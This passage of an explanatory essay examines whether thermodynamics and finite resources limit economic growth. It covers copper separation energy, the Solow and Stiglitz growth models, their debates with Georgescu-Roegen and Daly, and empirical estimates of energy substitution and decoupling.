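Take an ideal mixture, in which the atoms neither attract nor repel one another any more than they would in the pure substances. If one atom in a thousand is copper, each copper atom has a thousand times as many places to be as it would in pure copper. Entropy rises with the logarithm of the number of arrangements, so scattering the copper raised its entropy by

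8.314 × ln(1,000) ≈ 57 joules per kelvin for each mole of copper

The least work needed to separate copper from the material it is mixed with is the entropy of mixing multiplied by the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 K, this is about 17,000 joules per mole of copper (a fixed number of atoms, weighing 63.5 grams), or 0.27 megajoules per kilogram. A 2-kilowatt kettle uses that much energy in a little over two minutes.

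| Copper atoms in the mixture | Least energy to extract 1 kg |
|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.27 MJ |
| 1 in a million | 0.54 MJ |
| 1 in a billion | 0.81 MJ |

Diluting the copper a thousandfold, from one part in a thousand to one part in a million, only doubles the minimum energy needed to extract it, from 0.27 to 0.54 megajoules per kilogram. The last few atoms are the hardest to extract, but the total is still finite. Removing every atom of copper from the one-in-a-thousand mixture takes a minimum of about 0.31 megajoules per kilogram on average. This contradicts the claim that no amount of energy would be enough for complete recycling. At one part in a million, the minimum for 100 million tonnes of copper, several times what the world refines in a year, would be less than a ten-thousandth of the world's present annual energy supply.

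Separating copper in practice takes far more energy than the theoretical minimum, mainly because people have to handle all the material that isn't copper. If a tonne of rock contains a kilogram of copper, just lifting the rock 100 metres out of a pit takes about 1 megajoule, more than three times the theoretical minimum. If the copper is a thousand times more dilute, getting the same kilogram means lifting a thousand tonnes, which takes about 1,000 megajoules. The work of digging, crushing and pumping rises in direct proportion to the dilution, while the theoretical minimum rises only with its logarithm.

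Chemistry adds to the energy needed. Where copper forms separate mineral grains, a mine can crush the rock and pick out the grains. Where single copper atoms have replaced other atoms inside ordinary rock, the mine has to break down the rock chemically. Scarce metals occur in both ways, and Ayres explains that distinct minerals usually formed where molten material pushed up into the crust. The minimum energy also assumes an extremely slow, frictionless process and a device that captures only copper. Actual mines use far more energy than the minimum, and they use more as their ores get poorer.

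Metal is not necessarily harder to recover from dispersed waste than from poor ore. Hammond and Winnett report Cleveland and Ruth's view that recovering it from waste should be no harder than extracting it from average rock or seawater. They accept that perfect recycling is impractical, but conclude that energy rather than matter ultimately limits production.

### What remains of the argument

Every real process still needs some available energy, and reversing one takes more. Hammond and Winnett report that burning a fossil fuel destroys between a quarter and a third of its available energy before an engine turns any of the heat into work. A chemist could turn the carbon dioxide from Georgescu-Roegen's locomotive back into solid carbon, but this would take at least as much available energy as burning the carbon could have provided. Better knowledge, from people or AI, can bring a process's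 energy use closer to the thermodynamic minimum but never below it.

Machines and buildings also need upkeep. Jackson defends Georgescu-Roegen without relying on the fourth law, by pointing out that iron rusts, concrete crumbles and even silicon chips degrade. If machines and buildings lose 5 per cent of their material a year, an economy with 1,000 tonnes of them has to replace 50 tonnes each year, and one with 10,000 tonnes has to replace 500. Replacing this material takes energy, and sunlight arrives at a fixed rate. An economy that ran on sunlight would therefore have a maximum physical size, even though it could last as long as the Sun kept the Earth habitable.

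This makes Daly's steady state physically possible, at least for some materials. Kåberger and Månsson think industry could use solar energy to recycle the more abundant elements, and that future generations need not have fewer resources than people have today. They do not claim this for every rare metal. They also reject some economists' view that thermodynamics is too unimportant to include in economic theory. According to Lozada, engineers know of many processes that the entropy law makes impossible, but economists' models rule out very few of them.

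## Substitution for resources in growth theory

Physics sets the minimum energy needed to smelt a tonne of steel, but it doesn't determine how much value an economy can get from that energy. Economists study this second question with growth models, which are equations that track output, capital and population over time. The models' conclusions follow mathematically from their assumptions, so most of the debate has been about the assumptions.

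The models in dispute date from 1974. Couix traces them to *The Limits to Growth*, which Robert Solow, the founder of modern growth theory, said he had been "suckered into reading" like everyone else. Solow and Joseph Stiglitz criticised the report's methods, and each then published a model of an economy that can't produce anything without a finite resource such as oil. Both found conditions under which consumption never has to fall.

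### Solow's condition

Solow asked whether a constant population could consume the same amount every year forever. He used the formula behind the corn example, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas production function:

output = capital^α × resource use^β × labour^γ, where α + β + γ = 1

The exponents are output elasticities, so if α is 0.3, 1 per cent more capital raises output by about 0.3 per cent. Solow proved that constant consumption is possible if, and only if, α is greater than β.

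If output and labour stay constant while capital grows, required resource use falls in proportion to capital^(−α/β). With α at 0.3 and β at 0.05, α/β is 6, so doubling capital cuts required resource use to 1/64 of its original level.

Suppose this economy has 300 units of capital and produces 100 units of output a year, of which people consume 95 and invest 5. After *t* years, it has 300 + 5*t* units of capital. Capital doubles in 60 years, and after 540 years it is ten times its original size, when resource use is a millionth of what it was. Adding up resource use over all future time gives

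total use = starting yearly use × 60 ÷ (α/β − 1)

which is 12 times the starting yearly use. A stock that would run out in 12 years at the starting rate therefore lasts forever. The total includes the resources that go into making the new capital.

The total is finite only if α/β is greater than 1. If α and β are equal, yearly use falls too slowly, like the series 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …, whose sum grows without limit. Changing the saving rate doesn't help. Investing a share β of output, 5 per cent in the example, uses the least of the resource for any given level of consumption, and even that exhausts any finite stock unless α is greater than β.

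The result also depends on capital never wearing out. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) find that a constant rate of decay undermines the result. If 5 per cent of the capital in the example wore out each year, replacing it would take 15 units of output at the start. By the time capital reached 3,000, replacing it would take 150 units, which is more than the economy produces. People could not keep substituting more capital for the resource, because maintaining that capital would require more of the resource.

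### Stiglitz's condition

Stiglitz let the population grow at a rate *n* and added technical progress, which raises the output from given inputs at a rate λ. Suppose consumption per head stays constant, so that output and capital both grow at the rate *n*, while resource use falls at a rate *r*. In a Cobb-Douglas function, growth rates add up, weighted by the exponents:

n = λ + αn − βr + γn

Since 1 − α − γ equals β, this simplifies to n = λ/β − r. A finite stock can last forever only if resource use keeps falling, so *r* must be positive. This gives Stiglitz's condition:

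n < λ/β

The ratio λ/β is the rate of resource-augmenting technical progress, the rate at which technology increases the work each unit of the resource can do. It must be higher than the rate of population growth. If the population is constant, any positive rate is enough.

The condition is very easy to meet when β is small. With λ at 1 per cent and β at 5 per cent, λ/β is 20 per cent a year, so a population growing at 1 per cent could cut its resource use by 19 per cent every year without becoming poorer. After a century, though, each unit of the resource would have to do the work of nearly 500 million units today. Stiglitz also assumes this progress rather than explaining where it comes from, as Groth and Schou (2002) point out.

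### What both models assume

Both results require that resource productivity, the output per unit of the resource, can rise without limit. In Solow's model, more capital raises it, and in Stiglitz's model, technical progress can raise it too.

Solow openly chose to study the case where production needs some of the resource but has no minimum requirement per unit of output, because it was the "interesting" one. If people could produce things without the resource, he wrote, it would add nothing new to the problem, and if resource productivity had a maximum, no level of consumption above zero could continue forever. These are good reasons for a theorist to study the case, but they aren't evidence that real economies work that way.

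Real production is unlikely to fit the formula at its extremes. If capital and labour stay fixed and β is 0.05, cutting resource use to a millionth of its former level only halves output.

### The ceiling when substitution is difficult

The opposite conclusion follows from changing one assumption. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. A more general function lets it take any constant value *s*. Let X stand for capital and labour together and R for the yearly flow of the resource, and measure output, X and R as multiples of their present values, so that all three start at 1. Then

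output = [(1 − b) × X^(−(1−s)/s) + b × R^(−(1−s)/s)]^(−s/(1−s))

Here *b* is the share of income that goes to the resource at the start. If *s* is below one, the powers of X and R are negative, so the term containing X shrinks towards zero as capital and labour grow without limit. With R fixed at 1, only *b* remains inside the brackets, and output can never exceed

maximum output = b^(−s/(1−s)) times its present level

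| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Maximum output if b is 5% | Maximum output if b is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 2 times | about 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 160,000 times | 10,000 times |

The ceiling is therefore extremely sensitive to *s*, which economists have found hard to measure. An elasticity of 0.2 would stop growth almost at once, while 0.8 would allow centuries of growth at ordinary rates.

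Output approaches the ceiling gradually. With *s* at 0.5 and *b* at 5 per cent, ten times as much capital and labour multiplies output by about 7, and a hundred times as much multiplies it by about 17. As these inputs grow, the resource's share of income rises from 5 per cent to 34 per cent and then to 84 per cent, so most of the economy's income would go to the owners of mines, oil wells and land.

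If the resource comes from a finite stock instead of a fixed yearly flow, the ceiling applies to the output from each unit extracted. Total output over all future time is then finite, so no constant level of output can last. If the elasticity is above one, however, production can continue without the resource. With *s* at 2 and *b* at 5 per cent, losing the resource completely would reduce output by only about 10 per cent.

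Resource-augmenting progress lifts the ceiling. If each unit of the resource comes to do the work of A units, A × R replaces R in the formula, and the maximum becomes

maximum output = A × b^(−s/(1−s)) times its present level

If A reaches 10, a ceiling of 20 rises to 200. If A grows by 2 per cent a year forever, the ceiling doubles about every 35 years, without limit. A finite stock can then also last forever, because people can use about 2 per cent less of the resource each year and still get the same amount of work from it. At that rate of decline, a stock equal to 50 years' use at the starting rate never runs out.

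The table below shows which assumptions lead to which limits. The finite-stock results assume a constant population, and the fixed-flow results assume unlimited capital and labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Resource-augmenting progress | Finite stock | Fixed yearly flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above one | None | Constant output possible | No ceiling |
| Exactly one | None | Constant output possible if α > β and capital does not decay | No ceiling |
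| Below one | None | Output must fall towards zero | Ceiling |
| Below one | Up to a limit | Output must fall towards zero | Higher ceiling |
| Below one | Steady and unlimited | Constant output possible | No ceiling |

When the elasticity is below one, whether output can grow indefinitely depends on whether A has a maximum. Extra workers and machines, including any that AI provides, bring an economy closer to its output ceiling but do not raise it.

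### The exchange of 1979

Stiglitz and Georgescu-Roegen both took part in a 1976 conference at Resources for the Future, an American research institute. *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979) contains Stiglitz's paper and Georgescu-Roegen's comments on it.

Stiglitz pointed out that present experience is a poor guide to the elasticity of substitution as resource use approaches zero, which is the value that matters. Substitution might become harder once people have used up the easy options, or easier if scarcity made them switch to a completely different technology.

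He still thought the past offered a rough test. If the elasticity were far below one, resources that became scarcer should have taken a rapidly growing share of national income. He saw few such shifts over the previous hundred years. Land's share, once as much as half of national income, had fallen a long way even though there were many more people per hectare.

This is useful evidence against a very low elasticity, but Stiglitz himself recognised an obvious weakness in it. Land's share could also have fallen because technical progress made each hectare as productive as several had been, in which case the elasticity might still be low. He suspected that the data would let optimists and pessimists "continue arguing their case". Even so, he put the burden of proof on the pessimists, who had to show that people could not easily switch to production methods and goods that use fewer resources,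 that tastes would not adapt, and that the prospects for better technology were poor.

Georgescu-Roegen replied that optimists had never proved substitution was easy, so they had no right to demand proof that it was hard. He also rejected the appeal to the past. Doctors can predict hardened arteries in old age because they have watched millions of people grow old, but someone who had watched only one person, until age thirty, might conclude that arteries never harden. Humanity has only its own history to go on, and that history includes what he called a "mineralogical bonanza". He had a low opinion of statistical tests in general, and compared the econometrician to a sculptor who can prove that there is a beautiful Madonna inside almost any log.

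Georgescu-Roegen's best-known charge was that Solow and Stiglitz had performed a "conjuring trick" by replacing resources with capital in their models and forgetting that making capital uses up resources. Couix shows that this charge fails. In both models, new capital comes out of output, which is made with the resource, so the models already account for the resources used to make capital. They avoid exhaustion because resource productivity rises fast enough to make up for the resources used. Georgescu-Roegen's remaining claim is that technology has a limit, which in these models means that A has a maximum. He asserted this but did not prove it.

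### The exchange of 1997

Neither Solow nor Stiglitz answered Georgescu-Roegen in print during his lifetime. In 1997 *Ecological Economics* devoted an issue to him, in which Daly revived the criticism. According to the journal's editorial, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* (1997), the editors saw Daly's paper as almost a direct challenge and invited both men to reply. Because the replies seemed to raise more questions than they answered, the editors also asked other economists to comment.

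In the critique, which he later reprinted in *Ecological Economics and Sustainable Development*, Daly compared a production function to a recipe. Solow's early growth models included only capital and labour, like a cake recipe that lists a cook and a kitchen but no ingredients. Solow and Stiglitz later added natural resources, the flour, sugar and eggs, but Daly complained that their cook could still make the cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients, by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens.

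The joke represents the formula accurately. If the exponent on ingredients is 0.05, about 1,400 times as many cooks and kitchens would make a thousand times as much cake from the same ingredients. No real bakery could do this, because a cake can't weigh more than its ingredients.

Daly then overstated the point by arguing that if the amount of resources is fixed, extra labour and capital must add nothing to output, because there is no material for the extra output to consist of. But extra labour can still increase output at first by turning waste into product, as the careful baker does by spilling less flour.

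In a brief reply, Solow agreed that economic activity must obey the conservation of matter, but thought the entropy law had no immediate practical importance for modelling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly answered that the law has everyday consequences, since nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice and energy conversion can only be so efficient. Daly was right, because the Carnot limit already applies to power stations, though Solow's remark does fit the heat death of the solar system. Solow himself had noted in 1974 that thermodynamics restricts recycling.

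Solow also described substitution between renewable and non-renewable resources as "the essence of the matter". That may be right, but his 1974 model contains no renewable resource. Daly objected that replacing one natural resource with another doesn't show that an economy can manage with less of them in total. He is correct, but switching from coal to sunlight would still remove the problem of a finite stock of fuel.

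Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years. He said that economists write the equations as if they ran to infinity, but nobody takes that literally. Several commentators thought he had invented this time limit to escape the criticism. That was unfair, because he had already written in Smith's volume that he was concerned with the "more immediate future" and not with long-run problems from thermodynamics. But the time limit fits badly with Solow's model, which is about whether consumption can last forever.

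This defence is also weaker if growth speeds up, because output reaches its ceiling sooner. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a resource share of 5 per cent, the ceiling is 20 times initial output. Growth of 3 per cent a year multiplies output only about 6 times over 60 years, but growth of 30 per cent a year would reach the ceiling in about 11 years.

Stiglitz used a drinks can to illustrate technical progress. A pound of aluminium always contains a pound of aluminium, he wrote, but a 12-ounce can needed far less of it than a few years earlier. More precise machines also waste less of a scarce material, and the machines can be made from more abundant ones. These are good examples of resource-augmenting progress, but they don't show that it can go on forever, since a can will always need walls strong enough to hold the drink.

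Robert Ayres took a position between the two sides. He had opposed the pessimists since at least 1973, when he took the optimistic side in a public debate on *The Limits to Growth*. He accepted that every service has a material base, but denied that there is a finite limit to the services people can get from a given amount of material, since they can reuse, repair and recycle it and find ways to need less of it. He wrote that nobody could define the least material needed for a unit of economic welfare, with the obvious exception of food and drink. Daly asked whether clothing and shelter weren't obvious exceptions too. By the time he wrote *Turning point* (2006), Ayres had begun to doubt that exponential growth would continue, although he still rejected the argument from entropy.

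### What output is measured in

Much of the disagreement between Daly and Stiglitz arose because they used "output" to mean different things. Stiglitz measured it by the value of the services that goods provide. Daly thought a production function should describe physical quantities, like a recipe. He held that even services are physical output, because they consist of using something or somebody for a period of time. His example was a visit to a doctor, which is a measurable service even if it leaves the patient no better off.

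Each definition of output leads almost directly to its author's conclusion. If output is measured in kilograms, the conservation of matter limits it, since products can't weigh more than the materials that go into them. The same law limits the value of output only if there is also a limit on how much value a kilogram can have. An hour with a doctor who can cure an infection is worth far more than an hour with one who can't, though both may use much the same materials.

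Daly's definition is hard to apply to a whole economy because nobody can usefully add haircuts to tonnes of steel without using prices. Daly himself called this a fundamental problem for production functions of this kind. But measuring output by value doesn't prove that output can grow forever on a fixed supply of resources. People still need physical things, and a model that contains only value can't represent how much material and energy those things require.

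In 1999, the economist Jeroen van den Bergh tried to connect the two measures with a function that converts physical output into value. Couix finds that this restates the dispute without resolving it, because the question is then whether the function allows value to stay constant or grow while the physical flow shrinks.

### Building physical laws into production

Some economists have tried to settle the matter by deriving the limits on a production function from physics. Baumgärtner (2003), in *The Inada conditions for material resource inputs reconsidered*, which appeared in a journal in 2004, starts from the fact that all the material entering a process must leave it in either the product or the waste:

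resource used = ρ × output + resource in the waste

Here ρ is the smallest fraction of the product's weight that must consist of the resource. The amount in the waste can't be negative, so

output ÷ resource used ≤ 1/ρ

If a kilogram of a product must contain at least 100 grams of a metal, the minimum ratio of metal to product, ρ, is 0.1, and a kilogram of the metal can make at most 10 kilograms of the product. Each extra kilogram of the metal can also add at most 10 kilograms of output. A kilogram of iron screws needs at least a kilogram of iron, however much capital and labour the factory has.

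This contradicts the Inada conditions, which are standard assumptions in growth theory. One is that the extra output from one more unit of an input rises without limit as the amount of that input approaches zero. The Cobb-Douglas function satisfies this condition. The condition is reasonable enough for a factory about to hire its first worker, but it can't be true of the iron in a screw.

Baumgärtner extends the proof to a whole economy, with many raw materials, a range of intermediate goods made from them, and one final product. Even though manufacturers can replace one material or intermediate good with another, the limit still holds for every material that the final product must contain. The proof assumes, as Baumgärtner states, that the final product is a material good. It therefore covers an economy whose output is screws or cars, but not one whose output is the value of services, and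 doesn't refute Stiglitz's claim about value.

The proof also uses only the conservation of matter, not the entropy law. Daly's cake argument did the same, whereas Georgescu-Roegen's original argument was about energy. According to Couix, Frank Krysiak seems to be the only author who has put the conservation of both matter and energy into a formal model together with the entropy law. *Entropy, limits to growth, and the prospects for weak sustainability* (Krysiak 2005, published in a journal in 2006) applied these laws to weak sustainability, the view that a generation may use up natural resources if it leaves enough capital in their place. This account of the physics is more complete, but Krysiak, like Baumgärtner, measured goods by the matter and energy they contain. The resulting limits apply to physical output, and they apply to value only if there is also a limit on how much a kilogram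 or a joule can be worth.

### Why neither side proved its case

Couix concludes that neither side proved its claim. Georgescu-Roegen and Daly never established how much value people can get from a given amount of matter or energy, so they could not derive a limit on value from thermodynamics. Solow and Stiglitz never gave an account of how production works that would justify unbounded resource productivity.

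One problem with Solow and Stiglitz's argument is that they used "substitution" for several things: switching from oil to coal or sunlight, buying goods that need less fuel, or installing machines that save fuel. A model with one kind of capital, one resource and one product can't represent any of these directly. Machines that save fuel could also count as technical progress, which the model treats separately.

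Daly had suggested separating what people can do with existing technology from what they might do with future technology. Couix thinks this would clear up some of the confusion but undermine Solow's result, which depends on a Cobb-Douglas function. With the technology of any given moment, there is a limit to how much people can make from a tonne of material, so that function can't be right for very small amounts of the resource. Stiglitz's conclusion could survive in a model where substitution is difficult, as long as resource-augmenting progress continues. Economists would still have to find out whether such progress has a limit, and they can't learn that from a model, because its author has to assume one answer or the other.

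Solow later changed his approach, writing in 2009 that it was more sensible and realistic to think about the very long run in terms of a "backstop technology", such as solar or wind power, that can take over when an exhaustible resource runs out. Couix reads this as close to a concession to Georgescu-Roegen and Daly, although Solow did not mention them. The new approach also changes the question from whether an economy can last forever on a shrinking stock of oil to how much it can produce from a steady flow of sunlight.

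## Measured substitution and the link between growth and resource use

In growth theory, the prospects of an economy with limited energy depend on the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs, and on the rate at which technology raises the output from each unit of energy. Economists have estimated both from national statistics. Much of this work concerns the United States, whose records of fuel use and fuel prices go back to 1949.

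### Estimates from energy's share of income

Energy's share of income is spending on energy divided by total output. Suppose the price of energy doubles. If firms halve the energy they use per unit of output, the share stays the same, and the elasticity is one. If they can't save any energy, the share doubles, and the elasticity is zero. In general, as long as technology stays the same, the share moves in proportion to

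price^(1 − elasticity)

With an elasticity of 0.4, doubling the price would raise the share by about half.

*Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012) applied this reasoning to coal, oil and gas in the United States. Fossil fuel's share of income was about 3 per cent in 1949 and slightly lower by the early 1970s. It then rose steeply with the price of oil, fell from 1981 to the late 1990s, and rose again. An elasticity of one would have kept the share constant, so the Cobb-Douglas function that Solow and Stiglitz used doesn't fit these movements. But the share had no clear long-run trend, so Hassler and his colleagues could not rule out an elasticity of one over the very long run.

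Better technology can also reduce the energy used per unit of output, so its effect is hard to distinguish from that of substitution. One study assumed that technology changes smoothly and chose the elasticity of substitution that implied the smoothest path for technology. The estimate was 0.0044, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A boom can also make firms look less sensitive to price than they are, because it can raise both the price of energy and the amount people buy. Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, avoided this problem by using only price changes caused by oil supply shocks. With quarterly data for 1976 to 2022, they estimated an elasticity of 0.026, with other versions of the calculation giving 0.006 to 0.045. At 0.026, doubling the price of energy would reduce the energy used per unit of output by less than 2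 per cent.

These figures are tiny partly because few firms can replace a furnace within three months. An international comparison, *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020), reports much higher estimates, from 0.27 to 0.44, with a preferred value of 0.41. At that value, doubling the price of energy would cut energy use per unit of output by about a quarter.

Estimates of how easily capital replaces energy also depend on the type of data. Koetse, de Groot and Florax (2008), in *Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand*, combined earlier estimates and found an average of about 0.22 in studies that followed one place over time and about 0.59 in studies that also compared places. A likely reason is that countries with expensive energy have had decades to adapt their buildings and machines, while a study of one country mostly measures its reaction to recent changes.

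### Why substitution gets easier with time

Economists call one explanation "putty-clay". A haulage firm can choose between a lorry that burns 30 litres per 100 kilometres and a more expensive one that burns 25, but once it has bought a lorry, that lorry's fuel use is fixed. If fuel prices rise and the firm replaces a tenth of its lorries each year with the more efficient model, its fuel use falls by less than 2 per cent in the first year and by 17 per cent after ten. Casey (2017) built a model of this kind, in which research into saving energy also responds to prices, and it reproduces both the short-run and the long-run elasticity in US data.

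Research can extend the savings beyond what the best lorry now on sale can achieve. In *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) calculated how efficiently the US economy used fossil fuel. Efficiency barely changed from 1949 to 1973, then rose quickly just after oil became expensive. They infer that firms direct research towards whichever input is scarce. This involves a trade-off, because they found in a 2012 paper that technology for saving capital and labour tended to improve more slowly when energy-saving technology improved faster.

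Känzig and Williamson measure technology as a residual. When the elasticity of substitution is near zero, this residual is almost the same as output divided by energy use, so anything that raises that ratio counts as better technology, including a shift from steelmaking to banking. They checked for such effects and concluded that neither the changing mix of industries nor the growth of renewables could account for the improvement since the 1970s.

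They also found that energy price shocks explained only about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology after eight years. Most of the rest came from what they call energy-saving technology shocks, which they interpret as breakthroughs unrelated to prices, perhaps encouraged by government programmes such as the Energy Star efficiency scheme. The method partly guarantees this result, because it defines these shocks as whatever best explains the remaining variation. But patents for energy-saving inventions show a similar pattern, which makes the interpretation more credible.

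Hassler and his colleagues used their model to project the share of national income that would eventually go to energy. Their 2012 projection was roughly half, about ten times the post-war level, with slow growth in consumption. When they added an alternative energy source, the share fell to just under 30 per cent and consumption grew by almost 2 per cent a year. In *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (2019), they projected a long-run share for fossil energy of a little under 10 per cent, but 100 per cent if nobody directed research towards saving energy. In the version published in 2021, they concluded that consumption could keep growing even if energy prices rose forever.

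The same three economists therefore got answers ranging from a tenth of income to half, which shows how much the projection depends on the details of the model. They also had to assume that research would yield savings as it had in the past, which they called "a leap of faith" in their 2012 paper.

Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, dismisses directed technical change as a "magical trick" that assumes resources are easy to substitute. This is unfair to Hassler and his colleagues, whose model starts with almost no substitution. The criticism fits some models of clean energy better. Lebbe and Heylen (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy*, find that modellers set the elasticity too high more often than too low, and that investment in clean technology and infrastructure raises it. For the United States, Casey, Gao and Kruse-Andersen (2026), in *Some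 Macroeconomic Evidence on Substitution*, found an elasticity far below one just after a change in the price of dirty energy, rising slowly to about one. Solow thought that replacing exhaustible resources with renewable ones was the essence of the matter, and these results suggest that it is possible but slow.

### Ninety years of electricity prices

The price elasticity of demand is easier to estimate. It measures how much less of something people buy when its price rises, whether they replace it with something else or do without. Kudela, Havranek and colleagues (2026), in *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive*, collected 4,720 estimates from 462 studies, covering 1934 to 2024. After correcting for publication bias, they found an elasticity of −0.16 in the short run and −0.38 in the long run. A 10 per cent price rise therefore reduces electricity use by less than 2 per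 cent at first and by nearly 4 per cent eventually.

The correction matters because researchers are less likely to publish results that show no effect or an implausible one. In *Price Elasticity of Electricity Revisited* (Sikl, Irsova and colleagues, 2025), it cut the short-run average from −0.231 to −0.116 and the long-run average from −0.532 to −0.303. *The Price Elasticity of Heating and Cooling Energy Demand* (Gechert, Mey and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 5,000 estimates for buildings and found a long-run elasticity of −0.1 to −0.3 in both rich and poor countries.

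In a simple model with two inputs and constant output, the elasticity of substitution equals the absolute value of the demand elasticity divided by the non-energy share of income. With an energy share of 5 per cent, a demand elasticity of −0.38 corresponds to a substitution elasticity of 0.4. This is close to the international estimate of 0.41, but the agreement is partly coincidental because electricity users can also respond to higher prices by switching to gas or accepting a colder house.

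Kudela and colleagues found no upward trend in responsiveness to price over the nine decades, despite better meters and more automation. If anything, total consumption responded least in the settings with the most technology. This is evidence against the idea that smarter equipment automatically makes people more flexible about energy use, but equipment can still become more efficient without making its users more sensitive to price.

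None of these estimates covers copper or phosphate, which may be easier or harder to replace than energy. Metal prices are only weak evidence of how easily metals can be replaced. According to *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, the prices of lead, zinc and copper show no visible upward trend since the Second World War, whereas fossil fuel prices rose. Hassler and colleagues think better extraction methods are a plausible reason. If so, the prices are a poor guide to how well an economy could manage with less metal.

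### Growth with less energy and material

Decoupling is relative when output grows faster than resource use, and absolute when output grows while resource use falls. An economy could grow on a shrinking supply of resources only with absolute decoupling. If decoupling is only relative, with output growing by 3 per cent a year and energy use by 1 per cent, energy use still doubles in about 70 years.

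US output and fossil energy use rose together for about twenty years after the Second World War. From the 1970s, as Känzig and Williamson show, output kept growing exponentially while energy use grew much more slowly. Fossil energy use per person has fallen since the early 1970s, and so has the world's oil use per person. These declines do not necessarily mean absolute decoupling, because the population was also growing.

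A country can also appear to decouple by importing more. Suppose a country uses 100 million tonnes of materials a year, then closes steelworks that used 20 million and buys its steel abroad. A production-based account, which counts resources used inside the country, shows a fall of 20 per cent. A consumption-based account, which counts the resources used anywhere to make what the country buys, shows no fall if the foreign steelworks are equally efficient. The two accounts must agree for the world as a whole, because it has no imports or exports.

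*Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (Pueyo, 2019) cites seven studies from 2010 to 2018, all of which allow for trade, as evidence that absolute decoupling was not taking place. Pueyo adds that some data pointed to "recoupling", where resource use catches up with growth again. The paper argues against the prospect of green growth. Its list of studies ends in 2018, so it can't rule out more recent progress in particular countries.

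Pueyo also offers an explanation for why absolute decoupling is difficult. Producers learn from experience, so costs tend to fall as the total amount ever produced rises, a pattern known as Wright's law. Some improvement also comes with time, regardless of how much people produce. Pueyo applies both patterns to energy. Ignoring any physical minimum, and after growth has been steady for a long time,

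growth of energy use = (1 − learning rate) × growth of output − yearly improvement

The learning rate here is the percentage fall in energy per unit of output for each 1 per cent rise in cumulative production. Pueyo takes a yearly improvement of about 1 per cent from US data on money costs. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.3, energy use falls only if output grows by less than about 1.4 per cent a year. Energy use grows by 1.1 per cent when output grows by 3 per cent, and by 20 per cent when output grows by 30 per cent.

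AI could change this calculation by speeding up invention. To keep energy use constant while output grew by 30 per cent a year, the yearly improvement in efficiency would have to rise from 1 per cent to 21 per cent. Pueyo accepts that information technology might bring faster gains, but only until efficiency approaches its physical limit.

### Useful work as an explanation of growth

Energy statistics usually count the fuel that goes into an economy. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr looked instead at useful work, meaning the motion, heat and light that people get from that fuel. Furse (2025), in *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?*, illustrates the difference with a coal power station that supplies a light bulb. Of every 27 units of available energy in the coal, 8 reach the customer as electricity and 2 become light. More efficient power stations or bulbs would increase useful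 work without using more coal.

Ayres and Warr argued that growth in useful work explains most past economic growth, including much of what other economists attribute to technical progress. Furse sets out the reasoning with an identity:

output per worker = available energy supplied per worker × efficiency of conversion × output per unit of useful work

Worldwide, the available energy supplied to users per worker has been roughly stable since the 1970s, so any growth in output per worker since then must have come from the efficiency of turning that energy into useful work or from output per unit of useful work. Efficiency can't exceed 100 per cent, so if output per unit of useful work stayed constant, growth in output per worker would eventually need more energy per worker. Furse suggests that diminishing gains in efficiency help to explain why productivity growth has slowed in rich countries.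 The timing fits, but many other things changed over the same decades, and no physical law fixes the value people get from a unit of useful work.

Standard growth accounting gives energy a much smaller role, because it weights each input by its share of income. With a weight of 5 per cent, growth of 3 per cent a year in useful work adds only 0.15 percentage points to economic growth, so Ayres and Warr's explanation requires a far larger weight. But output can depend heavily on energy even when energy's share of income is small, as they argue. In the growth model with an energy share of 5 per cent, a sudden 10 per cent cut in energy reduces output by about 0.5 per cent if the elasticity of substitution is one, but by about 4.5 per cent if it is 0.02.

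Causation is harder to establish. Useful work and output could rise together because energy drives growth, or because richer people buy more heating and travel. Känzig and Williamson found effects in both directions. Output began to fall about a year after energy prices jumped by about 10 per cent. But when capital- and labour-saving technology improved, output rose and energy use rose with it. A close match between useful work and output therefore can't show how much of the growth was caused by energy.

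Historians disagree in much the same way about the Industrial Revolution. Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, cites Wrigley, Pomeranz and Allen among those who attribute it to new energy sources, and Mokyr and Clark among those who think energy was not critical. Lemoine's model allows for an intermediate position, in which coal did not start growth but removed a constraint that would have held it back.

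### Beyond the range of past data

The estimates made since 1979 can't settle Stiglitz's question of whether substitution gets harder or easier as a resource becomes very scarce, because they come from economies where energy was never close to running out. The oil shocks of the 1970s multiplied the price of oil, but no large economy had to run on a hundredth of its usual energy.

Extrapolated from these estimates, an elasticity between 0.27 and 0.44 would limit output to about 3 to 10 times its present level, assuming a fixed flow of energy, an energy share of 5 per cent and no further energy-saving progress. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year would reach that limit in roughly 40 to 80 years, and one growing by 30 per cent in 4 to 9 years. These figures are not forecasts, because real economies could expand their energy supply and improve their technology in the meantime. But fast growth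 would leave much less time for the slow adjustments that make the long-run elasticity higher than the short-run one.

No existing data cover an economy with abundant machine labour. Long-run estimates depend on decades of records, and widespread use of AI is only a few years old. Theory has not filled this gap either, because economic models of AI and robots generally ignore the energy that robots need, as Lemoine points out.

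Känzig and Williamson found that in the United States, improvements in technology that saves capital and labour raised energy use somewhat more than output. This is the closest statistical precedent for AI. If AI had the same effect, energy demand would grow at least as fast as the economy, unless AI also sped up research into saving energy.

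## How close industry is to its minimum energy use

Engineers can measure how much energy factories could still save in making a material such as steel or aluminium. They calculate the thermodynamic minimum for making a kilogram and compare it with what factories actually use. Statistics can only show how much energy an economy has already saved.

### How chemists calculate the minimum

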